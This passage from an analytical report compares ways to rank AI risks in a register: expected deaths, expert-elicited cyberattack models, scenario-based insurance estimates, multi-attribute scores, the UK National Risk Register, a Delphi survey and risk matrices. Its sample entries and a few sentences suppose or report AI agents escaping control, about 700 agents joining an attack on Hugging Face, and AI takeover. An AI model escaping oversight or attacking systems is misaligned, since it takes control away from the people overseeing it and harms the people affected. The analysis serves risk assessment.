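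2. They break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of completing every necessary step, and the damage from a success.
3. They estimate each quantity for a world without AI, using past rates, case studies and an expert's review.
4. They choose indicators of AI ability. These are usually benchmarks, standard sets of tasks, that resemble the attack and that the best models can't yet complete.
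5. They ask experts to connect the indicators to the scenario. A typical question is how likely a criminal gang would be to develop a certain kind of malware if its AI could reliably do one benchmark task but nothing harder. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the chance that the truth lies between them. The group then discusses the answers and each expert revises.
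6. A computer picks a value for every quantity from the experts' ranges, calculates the damage and repeats this many times. The results show how likely annual losses are to exceed, for example, $1 billion.

To check the third step, the researchers gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, including three they had deliberately falsified. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, working in a field with years of records.

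Murray and colleagues designed the procedure to cover loss of control too, but they tested it on cyberattacks. Loss of control has no attackers to count, so an assessor would have to count attempts by AI systems to escape control. Suppose that companies give AI agents a million long tasks a year, that agents try to escape control in one of every 1,000 tasks, and that one attempt in 50,000 leads to the harm in entry C. That harm would then occur 0.02 times a year on average, which gives the register's figures of about a 10% probability and 5 expected deaths over five years.

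This version of the formula treats attempts as independent. That is doubtful after the Hugging Face attack, in which about 700 agents joined one operation. We can't calculate a large group's chance of success from the success rate of agents acting alone.

### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the procedure to nine scenarios, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to espionage by the most capable states. In seven of them, expected damage was higher if attackers used the best AI available in October 2025 than if they used none. The relative increase was largest for the amateurs' emails. In some scenarios AI mainly attracted more attackers, while in others it improved their chance of success or increased the damage from each successful attack.

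In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the expected damage. The team approached 43 human experts and nine agreed to take part, which was enough for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight, including espionage and large-company ransomware, the team used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts. The simulated answers suggested that current AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. They also often had narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Removing the long upper end of a range lowers its mean even if the best guess hardly changes, so some of the apparent fall in risk came from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty.

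In the scenario with human experts, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied, so the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as high.

Murray and colleagues think their results can help set rough priorities, but they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They left out improvements in defence and assumed that attackers could get around an AI model's safeguards. They also suspect that the estimates miss rare, enormous attacks, because people find it hard to account for these when estimating an average.

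If 99 in 100 of the attacks in entry B kill 500 people but one in 100 shuts down enough hospitals to kill 100,000, the average toll per attack is about 1,500. B's expected deaths would triple from 100 to about 300. A single death toll doesn't show how much of the total comes from the extreme case, so an assessor should list the ordinary and the extreme case separately.

### Cyber, biology and automated research

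In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to express different AI companies' thresholds on common scales. Their results show the current limits of estimating expected harm. They estimated it for cyberattacks, found that they couldn't responsibly do so for biological attacks, and gave up on the measure for automated AI research.

The cyber model starts from an earlier estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 totaled $16.6 billion, which the researchers treat as a minimum. They divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. Ransomware attacks on large companies, for example, account for $100 billion, from 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed and cost $4 million each.

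They then estimated how much damage a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add if it were open to the public. In tests, that model had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 tries. For ransomware attacks on large companies, the researchers assumed that attempts would rise by 10% and that 60% of the additional attempts would succeed. That means 5,000 more attempts, 3,000 more successes and $12 billion more in damage. Across all ten kinds of attack, the added damage came to $67.9 billion a year.

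That total is much less reliable than it looks. The researchers chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack so that they would add up to $500 billion, and they assumed the number of extra attempts. When they multiplied separate estimates for each stage of the ransomware attack, they got a success rate of 8.4%, not 60%, which would reduce the $12 billion to about $1.7 billion. The calculation also assumes that AI doesn't help existing attackers, which could make the total too low. If AI raised the success rate of their 50,000 attempts from 50% to 60%, the addition would rise from $12 billion to $32 billion.

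Anterola and colleagues make firm claims only about a much lower threshold. On their model, public access adds more than $1 billion a year in losses wherever in the $100 billion to $1 trillion range the baseline lies. That would be enough to justify safeguards, but it helps little in deciding whether cyberattacks should rank above another entry with losses in the tens of billions.

For biological attacks, the researchers would have preferred to estimate casualties but did not produce a figure. Sophisticated attacks are too rare to show how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people they kill. Companies' tests don't make up for the missing data. A test would need to cover the whole process, be accepted by different developers and still distinguish the strongest models from weaker ones, and no existing test does all three.

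The structure of an attack makes partial tests hard to interpret. Suppose planning succeeds half the time and the laboratory work succeeds once in 1,000 tries. Even perfect advice on planning would only raise the overall chance from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000. But an attacker may have several ways to complete a stage. Three independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 27% chance that at least one works. The researchers also expect AI design tools and automated laboratories to weaken the practical barriers, so today's reassuring results may not last.

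The 2% in entry A is the kind of number they declined to give. A register that uses expected deaths needs a number in every cell, because a blank has the same effect on a ranking as a zero. An organisation can enter a wide range and use the mean of that range, as with takeover, and record that the figure comes from judgement.

Automated AI research has no precedent and could feed both misuse and loss of control, so its expected deaths can't be estimated by multiplying the steps along a single route to harm. The proposed threshold is instead AI progress at least five times as fast as its past trend for at least three months. The researchers measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculated that Claude Mythos Preview represented progress at about 2.7 times the earlier rate, which is below the threshold.

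The speed of research can be used to trigger safeguards, but it can't be ranked against expected deaths. This is another reason to keep automated research in the causal diagram instead of giving it its own row in the register.

### Estimating disasters without precedent

Critics can fairly object that a probability for an AI-aided pandemic or a takeover is only a guess. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) reply in *Dark Speculation* by drawing on terrorism insurance. A US government programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One scenario describes a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta and specifies the amounts of explosive and radioactive caesium, the wind direction and the time of day. Insurers know which buildings and workers they cover nearby, so they can work out what they would owe.

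The proposal applies the same routine to AI. A team writes a detailed account of a catastrophe, including the points at which somebody could have prevented it. Insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. This separation keeps the people who invented a gripping story from also deciding how likely it is. An agency then multiplies the estimated frequency by the estimated damage, adds the result to the estimates for disasters that have already occurred, publishes everything and commissions another scenario.

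Carpenter and colleagues calculate how much an analyst who skips this work underestimates expected loss. Suppose imagined disasters would happen λ times a year and cause an average loss of ξ each, for an expected annual loss of λξ. If an analyst who looks only at past events still thinks of a share π of these disasters, the analyst's estimate is too low by (1 − π)λξ. In the sample register, an assessor who demanded a precedent for every entry would have to leave out A and D. The remaining entries add up to 105 expected deaths, about 0.001% of the total.

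This is a good answer to anyone who would leave unprecedented disasters out, since that amounts to a guess of zero, which is a poor one. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that the numbers are invented. Carpenter and colleagues concede that nothing in the real world can correct the estimated loss from an imagined disaster. They assume in their model that the errors in such estimates average out to zero, which makes the final estimate less precise but doesn't bias it up or down. The errors won't cancel if the underwriters all lean the same way, whether because they have read the same alarming books or because they are all complacent.

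If underwriters estimate the risk of each detailed scenario separately, rather than that of the family of similar events it belongs to, the agency's total will partly reflect how many scenarios the writers produced. Ten takeover scenarios and one pandemic scenario would weight the register towards takeover. The agency can avoid this by fixing the families in advance and using the scenarios only to improve the estimate for each family.

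The method should work better for entry A than for entry D. Epidemiologists can estimate how many people a given virus would kill, much as insurers can estimate the damage from a bomb. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what AI systems would do after taking power. Even so, written scenarios would let a critic dispute a particular step, which a figure of 0.1% alone does not allow.

### Harms other than deaths

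A count of expected deaths leaves out the $5 billion lost in entry B and the $2 billion lost in entry C. Economists can convert money into deaths using the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $140 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation put the value at $13.2 million for 2023 and raises it with prices and incomes, so $14 million is a reasonable round figure for 2026.

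At that rate, B's $5 billion equals about 357 deaths and C's $2 billion about 143. Adding these to the actual deaths and multiplying by the likelihoods raises B from 100 to about 171 and C from 5 to about 19. The four entries stay in the same order. B would overtake the pandemic only if the value of a life were below about $25,000.

The conversion from financial losses to deaths matters more when entries are close together. People in poorer countries can pay less for safety, so using a lower local value for a life turns the same financial loss into more deaths. A global register needs one value for everyone, and choosing it is partly an ethical decision. Anterola and colleagues kept casualties as their unit for biological attacks partly to avoid adding a disputable conversion.

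Disempowerment is much harder to convert. If AI systems took permanent control but killed nobody, entry D would have zero expected deaths and rank below the escaped agents in entry C. Few people who worry about takeover would accept that result. To avoid it, an assessor has to give disempowerment a death equivalent, a number for how bad permanent loss of control over the future would be for each person compared with dying.

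The number can change the ranking even if it is small. Suppose takeover has a 0.1% chance and always leaves everyone alive. If disempowerment is a tenth as bad as death for each of 8 billion people, D scores 800,000, which is 20 times the pandemic's score. D outranks the pandemic if disempowerment is more than 1/200 as bad as death. This counts only people alive today, and including future generations could make the figure far larger.

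The value of a statistical life can't be used to convert humanity's loss of self-government into an equivalent number of deaths. It is estimated from choices about small risks to individuals, such as whether to pay for a safer car, and nobody has made such a choice about humanity's loss of self-government. Researchers could survey people about the trade-off, but the answers would depend heavily on the future the survey described, since life under AI rule might be comfortable or miserable.

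The analyst who fills in the spreadsheet is therefore the wrong person to choose the figure. An AI company is poorly placed too, because a low value would make its own products look safer. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide what level of risk is acceptable, and note that public consultation can inform the decision. The same reasoning applies to choosing a death equivalent. Until a regulator does so, an organisation can publish the ranking under several values, including zero, so that readers can see at which values takeover's rank changes.

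### Curves and extra weight for large disasters

Adding up expected deaths hides the difference between many small accidents and one enormous one. A frequency–severity curve keeps that information. It plots a number of deaths along the bottom and, at each point, how often events at least that deadly occur. For the sample register, assuming that the entries are independent, the curve would pass through these points:

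| Deaths in a single event | Chance of at least one such event in five years |
|---|---|
| 50 or more | 29.5% |
| 500 or more | 21.7% |
| 2 million or more | 2.1% |
| 8 billion | 0.1% |

A regulator can draw a limit on the same chart and require the whole curve to stay below it. Because the curve combines every entry, nobody can get under the limit by splitting one risk into three. US regulators of rocket launches once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, and later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined.

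Other industries offer little guidance on how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the annual chance that regulators accept for an event with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in 100 billion for tunnels and fixed installations in Switzerland to 1 in a million for the transport of dangerous substances in the UK. The UK limit above which the risk is unacceptable is 1 in 10,000 a year. Entry D's 0.1% chance of killing everyone over five years is about 2 in 10,000 a year, twice that limit. The comparison is rough because the limit covers one activity in one country, but it suggests that Entry D would fail even a lenient standard.

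The slope of the line shows how much extra weight a regulator gives to large disasters. Suppose a regulator accepts a 1-in-a-million annual chance of 1,000 deaths. If it treats every death equally, it should accept a 1-in-a-billion annual chance of a million deaths, because the expected toll is the same. A regulator that gives large disasters extra weight might accept only a 1-in-a-trillion chance.

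A register can do the same by raising each death toll to a power above one before multiplying by the likelihood. With a power of 1.2, D's lead over A grows from a factor of 200 to about 1,050, and the break-even probability falls from 5 in a million to about 1 in a million. Each death in the takeover then counts about five times as much as each death in the pandemic.

Giving extra weight to deaths in large disasters needs a justification, because someone who dies in a small accident loses just as much as someone who dies in a large one. Large disasters can cause further deaths by overwhelming hospitals, bringing down governments and leaving too few people to rebuild, but an assessor can add those deaths directly to the toll. An assessor who also raises the toll to a power counts the same harm twice.

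## Scoring several kinds of harm on one scale

To express every harm in deaths, someone has to decide how many deaths would be as bad as a wave of ransomware or the loss of self-government. Many organisations avoid that question by rating each kind of harm separately and combining the ratings into a multi-attribute score. They are still making trade-offs between harms, but these are harder to see because they depend on the scales, the weights and the rule for combining the ratings.

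### Building a score

The assessor begins by choosing attributes, which are the kinds of harm to rate. Deaths, economic loss and damage to institutions would cover most of the sample register. Leaving an attribute out has the same effect as rating it zero, so a takeover that left everyone alive and prosperous would score zero if the list included only deaths and economic loss. Attributes can also overlap, so if hospital closures raise the ratings for both deaths and disrupted services, the total counts some of the harm twice.

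Each attribute then needs a scale, for example from 0 for no harm to 5 for the worst level, with a description of every level in between.

The assessor has to set the weights after the scales, because each weight depends on how much it would be worth to move that attribute from the worst level on its scale to the best. A general belief that deaths matter more than institutions isn't enough to set a weight. If the worst level for deaths is "more than 1,000" and the worst for institutions is permanent loss of self-government, most people would give up far more to avoid the second outcome, so institutions should get the larger weight. If the assessor then extended the scale for deaths to 8 billion, the weight on deaths would have to rise steeply, even though nobody's values had changed.

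The last step is to combine the ratings, and the choice of rule can decide the result. In an example with invented ratings, the escaped agents in entry C get a 3 for causing 50 deaths, a 4 for causing $2 billion in losses and a 1 for damage to institutions. A takeover that kills five people and does little economic damage but permanently ends self-government gets 1, 1 and 5 in the same categories.

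| Rule | Escaped agents (3, 4, 1) | Takeover with few deaths (1, 1, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Weighted sum, with 80% of the weight on institutions | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| Product | 12 | 5 |
| Maximum | 4 | 5 |

The plain average puts a few runaway agents above a permanent takeover. The weighted sum reverses the order, because it is weighted on the assumption that avoiding the worst institutional outcome is worth eight times as much as avoiding the worst level of either deaths or economic loss. The product gives higher scores to events that do some harm of every kind. A takeover that killed nobody would score zero overall, because its rating for deaths would be zero. The maximum counts only the worst rating, so takeover scores 5 regardless of how many people it kills.

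A different kind of product avoids the problem with zeros by multiplying the shares of value that each harm leaves intact. With the same weights as before, the takeover's deaths leave 98% of what people value, its economic damage leaves 98%, and its damage to institutions leaves 20%. Multiplying these gives 19%, so the takeover destroys 81% of what people value. By the same calculation, the escaped agents destroy 27%.

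Multi-attribute utility theory, a branch of decision theory, derives such rules from assumptions about consistent choice. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a post on the management blog Eight to Late, contrasts it with the many scoring methods that have little or no theory behind them. An assessor can also use these assumptions to see where a rule will fail. For example, a weighted sum assumes that losing $1 billion is equally bad whatever else happens. This is reasonable for a cyberattack but not for human extinction, because nobody would be left for the financial loss to affect.

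An organisation may choose its rule without much thought. Oracle's *Risk Scoring Method Description*, from a project software manual, describes a setting that makes a risk's overall impact either the highest or the average of its ratings. A user who picks the average because it sounds moderate may move takeover to the bottom of the register.

### How the British register scores impact

The UK's National Risk Register is a useful model because it puts accidents, diseases and deliberate attacks on one scale. For each risk, officials take the worst plausible version of the event, which they call a "reasonable worst-case scenario", and rate its effects from 0 to 5 in seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international relations and the environment. They then give the scenario an overall impact score from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic) and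 a likelihood score from 1 to 5.

The examples of deaths and costs come from the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025). The likelihood bands below come from the 2026 edition.

| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
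| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The impact bands seem unchanged in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that, in the new edition, a "moderate" cyberattack on data centres means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds, which matches a 3 in the 2025 table.

The UK government explains less clearly how officials turn the seven ratings into one. In 2025 it wrote only that they combine the ratings. Its guide to the 2026 edition describes impact as "driven by the most severe consequences across seven dimensions", which sounds much more like a maximum than an average, although the guide contains no formula.

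A change between the two editions also suggests a maximum rule. The impact score for the failure of drinking-water supplies rose from 1 in 2025 to 5 in 2026, which the government attributes to further analysis that found much larger effects on essential services. In a plain average of the seven dimensions, raising one of them from 0 to 5 would add only about 0.7 to the overall score. The change isn't proof, because other dimensions may have risen too, but an average would rise this much only if nearly all of them increased greatly.

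The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) does use an average. It covers infectious diseases and extreme weather, and borrows some scenarios from the national register. Its top band for deaths starts at 5,001, so an epidemic that killed 1,500 people would get a 5 for deaths in the national register and a 4 in the HSRA. The agency acknowledges that the same scenario can get slightly different impact scores in the two documents.

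The choice between these rules matters a great deal for a takeover with few deaths. If officials gave it a 5 for security and a 0 for everything else, its overall impact would be 5 under a maximum rule and 0.7 under an average. It might not reach the scoring stage. In an earlier internal description of the method, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, officials wrote that a risk with a 0 in several impact categories was unlikely to qualify for the register. Likelihood would be less of an obstacle, because the same document generally required at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year, and entry D's 0.1% over five years is about 20 times that per year.

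The British scale also measures mainly harm within the UK. A global AI company that copied the bands would be using a scale designed for a country of about 70 million people, on which every disaster with more than 1,000 deaths gets the same rating. (The British government itself treats AI as a chronic risk, which it assesses by a separate method.)

### A survey of 272 experts

The largest attempt to score AI risks on a common scale is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland published in June 2026. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three.

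The 24 risks range from discrimination to multi-agent failures, and each expert rated only those in which they claimed expertise. For each risk, the expert divided 100 points among five severity levels to show how likely each level was over the next five years. They did this under two scenarios: "business as usual", which assumed no additional measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations", which assumed that governments and companies would make cost-effective efforts. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

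Each level had a description for each of ten areas of harm: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
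| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The research group MIT FutureTech explains on the study's website that if a risk could cause several types of harm, experts were to use the highest level that applied. An AI takeover that killed nobody could therefore still count as catastrophic because of its other harms.

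Three of the 24 risks are most relevant to comparing misuse with loss of control. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who use AI as a weapon. "AI misalignment" covers systems that act against human goals. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, hacking and self-copying, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or an accident. The average chances of catastrophic harm by late 2030 were as follows.

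| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | Shown only on a chart | 9% |

The survey reports that mitigations lowered the figure for misalignment by 8 percentage points to 9%, which implies 17% before mitigations. That is within the intervals for both other risks, so the survey is weak evidence for ranking misuse above loss of control. The panels also differed, with 125 of the 272 experts claiming expertise in misalignment and 84 in weapons and cyberattacks. People who specialise in a danger may be especially worried about it.

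The intervals describe uncertainty about the panel's average opinion, so they would shrink if more experts of the same kind took part, even if all of them were wrong. The researchers caution that their experts were not proven forecasters, that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually concerned, and that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. The experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were, particularly for unprecedented risks such as misalignment. Some argued that current AI has no goals of its own, while others thought misalignment was unlikely but could become catastrophic very quickly. The experts had all answered by November 2025, eight months before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

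The study also ranks risks by average severity, with negligible counting as 1 and catastrophic as 5. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and competitive dynamics (companies or countries racing to build AI) tie at 3.49, yet the experts gave the first two about a 21% chance each of catastrophe and competitive dynamics 16.6%. This scoring makes the step from severe to catastrophic equal to the step from negligible to minor. A risk that always causes a few dozen casualties would average 3, the same as a risk with an even chance of doing nothing or killing everyone. An organisation that uses the survey should therefore use the whole distribution, or at least the chance of catastrophe, rather than the average severity.

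The experts' worries didn't follow the severity scores closely. When the researchers asked them to pick the three risks that concerned them most, overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked twentieth by severity. The researchers suggest that the scale may miss something the experts care about, or that people judging risks outside their own field pick ones that readily come to mind.

### Harms that share a level

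A maximum rule works only if the harms at each level are about equally bad, and the researchers doubt that theirs are. They note that authoritarian lock-in, a dictatorship that nobody can ever remove, might belong at the same level as 100 million deaths instead of 1 million.

The financial thresholds raise the same problem. The catastrophic level starts at 1 million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which implies a value of $100,000 per death. At the $14 million per death used in the expected-death calculation, $100 billion equals only about 7,000 deaths. A cyberattack could therefore count as catastrophic while doing less than a hundredth of the harm of the smallest catastrophic pandemic. The level below is stranger still, because it groups an authoritarian takeover with a loss of $100 million, which a large company might survive without much trouble.

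This makes it hard to compare the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks with the 17% for misalignment. If experts on cyberattacks were mostly thinking of $100 billion losses and experts on misalignment were mostly thinking of extinction, misalignment would be by far the greater risk despite its lower percentage. Weapons and cyberattacks could instead be the far greater risk if the misalignment experts had in mind expensive software failures and the others had in mind engineered viruses. The survey results don't show which is the case, because experts didn't have to say which harm would reach the level they chose.

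The British bands are more consistent, but the value they imply for a life rises with each level, because the starting point for deaths increases about fivefold while the starting point for cost increases tenfold. The lowest level starts at one death or £1 million, and the highest starts at 1,000 deaths or £10 billion, which is £10 million per death.

The Delphi scale also has a gap just below catastrophe. In a pilot with six experts, participants pointed out that $10 billion was too low a threshold for catastrophe, because some AI risks may already cost more than that each year. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion but didn't change the level below, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level. They considered adding a sixth level but decided it would burden participants for little gain in precision.

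Better descriptions would help. One proposal is for a panel to first agree, in a separate Delphi study, on which harms are equally bad. The panel would have to decide how many deaths are as bad as permanent dictatorship, which is the question that separate ratings were supposed to avoid.

### Takeover comes last

An assessor could rank the risks in the sample register using bands that look reasonable. On the British likelihood bands, the pandemic (A), at 2%, scores 3; the cyberattack (B), at 20%, and the escaped agents (C), at 10%, both score 4; and takeover (D), at 0.1%, scores 1.

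On the Delphi severity levels, A and D both score 5. B scores 4 on both its 500 deaths and its $5 billion loss. C's 50 deaths alone would score 3, but its $2 billion loss scores 4, and the higher level counts. The British bands for deaths and costs would give the same four severity scores if the higher level also counted there.

The British register plots likelihood and impact on a grid, known as a risk matrix. Many organisations also multiply the two numbers. For the sample register, this gives 16 for B, 16 for C, 15 for A and 5 for D, so takeover ranks last. It ranks first by expected deaths, which is an example of rank reversal. B and C also get the same score, although B is worse on every count.

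Changing one part of the calculation at a time shows where the reversal comes from.

| Entry | Likelihood × severity | Likelihood + severity | Sum of logarithms, deaths capped at 1 million | Sum of logarithms, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: AI-aided pandemic | 15 | 8 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| B: AI-aided cyberattack | 16 | 8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| C: escaped AI agents | 16 | 8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| D: AI takeover | 5 | 6 | 3.0 | 6.9 |

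Multiplying the scores puts the pandemic below the cyberattack and the escaped agents. Each risk's two scores add up to 8, and when two numbers have a fixed sum, their product is largest when they are equal, so 4 × 4 is more than 3 × 5. But the band numbers are ranks, so their product has no clear meaning. A risk with a likelihood score of 4 is about five times as likely as one with a score of 3, even though 4 is only a third more than 3.

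Adding the scores removes that problem but still leaves takeover last, because the steps on the two scales are very different sizes. Reducing the probability from B's 20% to D's 0.1%, a factor of 200, lowers the score by three points. Increasing the deaths from 500 to 1 million, a factor of 2,000, raises it by one.

Base-10 logarithms make the steps equal, because each extra point then means a tenfold increase on either scale. The third column of figures adds the logarithms of the probability and the number of deaths, with deaths capped at 1 million per event. Takeover moves up to second place but stays behind the pandemic because, under the cap, 2 million deaths and 8 billion deaths both count as 1 million.

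Without the cap, takeover scores −3 + 9.9 = 6.9, the pandemic 4.6, the cyberattack 2.0 and the escaped agents 0.7, which restores the order D, A, B, C. The order necessarily returns because adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product, so the final column contains the logarithms of expected deaths.

An organisation that prefers whole numbers can round each logarithm down before adding. The scores become 6 for D, 4 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Coarse bands can preserve a ranking if every step is the same size, the top band has no upper limit and the assessor adds the scores, so they are not the main problem.

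Even on a logarithmic scale, the assessor has to convert different harms to one unit and add them before taking the logarithm. Otherwise, a takeover that kills nobody has no score, because zero has no logarithm. Adding separate logarithms for deaths, money and institutions would amount to multiplying those harms, which gives odd results. If disempowerment again counts as a tenth as bad as death, a takeover without deaths scores 5.9 and still ranks first.

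The multiplied score also responds poorly to new evidence. If evidence doubled the chance of takeover from 0.1% to 0.2%, its score would double to 10 but still rank last. Takeover would not outrank the cyberattack until its five-year chance exceeded 5%, which would mean about 400 million expected deaths, compared with 100 for the cyberattack. Yet raising the cyberattack's chance from 24% to 26% would lift its score from 16 to 20. Using the British two-year window for malicious risks would lower the pandemic's chance to about 0.8% and its score from 15 to 10.

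### Worse than a coin toss

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) observed that national and international standards had helped make risk matrices popular, although little research had tested whether they improved decisions. Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

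The errors are worst when likely events tend to be mild and severe events tend to be rare. Suppose likelihood and damage both run from 0 to 1, and a matrix divides each scale at 0.5. It rates a risk "low" if both numbers are below 0.5 and "medium" if only one is. A risk with a likelihood of 0.1 and damage of 0.65 is medium, with an expected loss of 0.065. A risk with a likelihood of 0.4 and damage of 0.35 is low, but its expected loss is 0.14, so the matrix ranks the two backwards. It does the same for any medium risk and low risk if each one's likelihood and damage add up to 0.75, as they do here.

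Eight to Late (2009), explaining Cox's argument, notes that this pattern is common and that a random ranking can do better than the matrix when it occurs. A register of AI risks will almost certainly have this pattern, because it lists frequent cyberattacks alongside a takeover that has never happened. The four entries in the sample register form six pairs. The multiplied scores put five of these pairs in the wrong order by expected deaths and tie the sixth. Tossing a coin for each pair would get three right on average.

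This comparison assumes that expected deaths rank risks correctly, which some people reject. Someone who objects that expected deaths let tiny probabilities dominate should state a rule for discounting those probabilities. The matrix instead discounts takeover because of where somebody drew the lines between bands.

Cox also argued that the categories are a poor guide to spending and that assessors can't rate severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain, as they are for takeover. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), a literature survey, repeats one of Cox's examples, in which a matrix ranks two fuel leaks in the wrong order, and argues for replacing matrices altogether with ranges of real quantities and probability distributions. This is good advice for cyberattacks, because past attacks provide data. For takeover, a distribution would rest on the same guesses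 as the matrix, but it would show how uncertain they are.

### What a matrix is good for

Defenders of matrices usually want them for a different purpose. The risk specialist Talbot (2018) accepts that inexperienced or biased users can get misleading ratings from them, but values them for presenting complex information in one picture and getting timely results from a workshop. A board that wouldn't read a probability distribution can see at once that takeover is in the corner for rare catastrophes. Talbot also objects that the only table of consequences in Cox's paper is a poor example of how to define them. Clearer definitions would make ratings more consistent, but they wouldn't remove a cap or make it sensible to multiply ranks.

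Emergency planning provides the stronger defence. The British government uses its matrix to compare risks and inform contingency plans, not to calculate a single score for each risk. In the internal document from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, officials divided the matrix into regions. Risks in the red region were likely to need a specific plan. Plans for common consequences, such as mass casualties or power cuts, could cover limited and moderate risks. For severe but less likely risks, officials were to decide from the evidence whether a specific plan was needed. Takeover would fall in this last region, so a planner would have to discuss it even though its multiplied score is the lowest in the register.

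A capped scale makes more sense for planning a response. Any event that kills far more than 1,000 people in the UK will probably require the full national response, so a planner gains little from a finer scale above that point. The cap becomes harmful when someone uses the same scores to divide a prevention budget, because preventing 8 billion deaths is worth much more than preventing 2,000.

An older UK government factsheet, *Factsheet2 National Security Risk Assessment*, explains that a higher priority doesn't automatically mean more resources, because some capabilities cost more than others and some already have enough money. The Delphi researchers give a similar caution about their own ranking. They asked how dangerous each risk was, not which measures would work, so a decision-maker might reasonably put a moderate risk that is easy to fix ahead of a catastrophic one that nobody knows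 how to reduce.

People can also use scores to check their first impressions. RAND's *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* (2018) describes a method that the research organisation developed for the US Department of Homeland Security, which has to compare natural disasters with terrorism and other threats. Groups of 8 to 20 people meet in workshops lasting five or six hours. Each participant ranks the risks, compares that ranking with a calculated one and revises their own. The group then discusses the risks and agrees on a joint ranking. Finally, participants give their individual rankings again, which may differ from the group's. RAND reports testing the approach with more than 200 risk managers and 100 members of the public in four countries.

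In a workshop on the sample register, a participant who had ranked takeover first would see that it came last by multiplied score and would have to work out why. If the cap was the reason, the group could discard the score. The participant might instead move takeover down after realizing they had never considered how unlikely a 0.1% chance is.

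## Ranking existential outcomes above everything else

An organisation that doesn't want takeover to come last can put existential outcomes in a tier above all other harms. This is lexical priority, under which any difference in the first concern outweighs every difference in the second. The name comes from the way dictionaries order words. "Azure" comes before "baa" because A comes before B, and later letters matter only when two words share the first.

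For a register, let E be the chance of an existential outcome if the organisation chooses a given option, and let H be the expected amount of all other harm. Option x is better than option y if

*E(x) < E(y), or E(x) = E(y) and H(x) < H(y)*

Entry D in the sample register, the AI takeover, comes first under this rule. If the other three entries can't end humanity, they follow in order of expected deaths, so the ranking is the same as with expected deaths alone. But the two methods can lead to different spending decisions, because a large enough cut in the pandemic risk can outweigh a small cut in the takeover risk under expected deaths but never under lexical priority.

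Giving existential risk a very large weight doesn't rank it above everything else, because even if it counted a billion times as much as other harm, enough other harm would still outweigh it. A register that follows the ranking strictly therefore needs two columns, one for existential risk and one for other harm, instead of a single score.

### The case for a first tier

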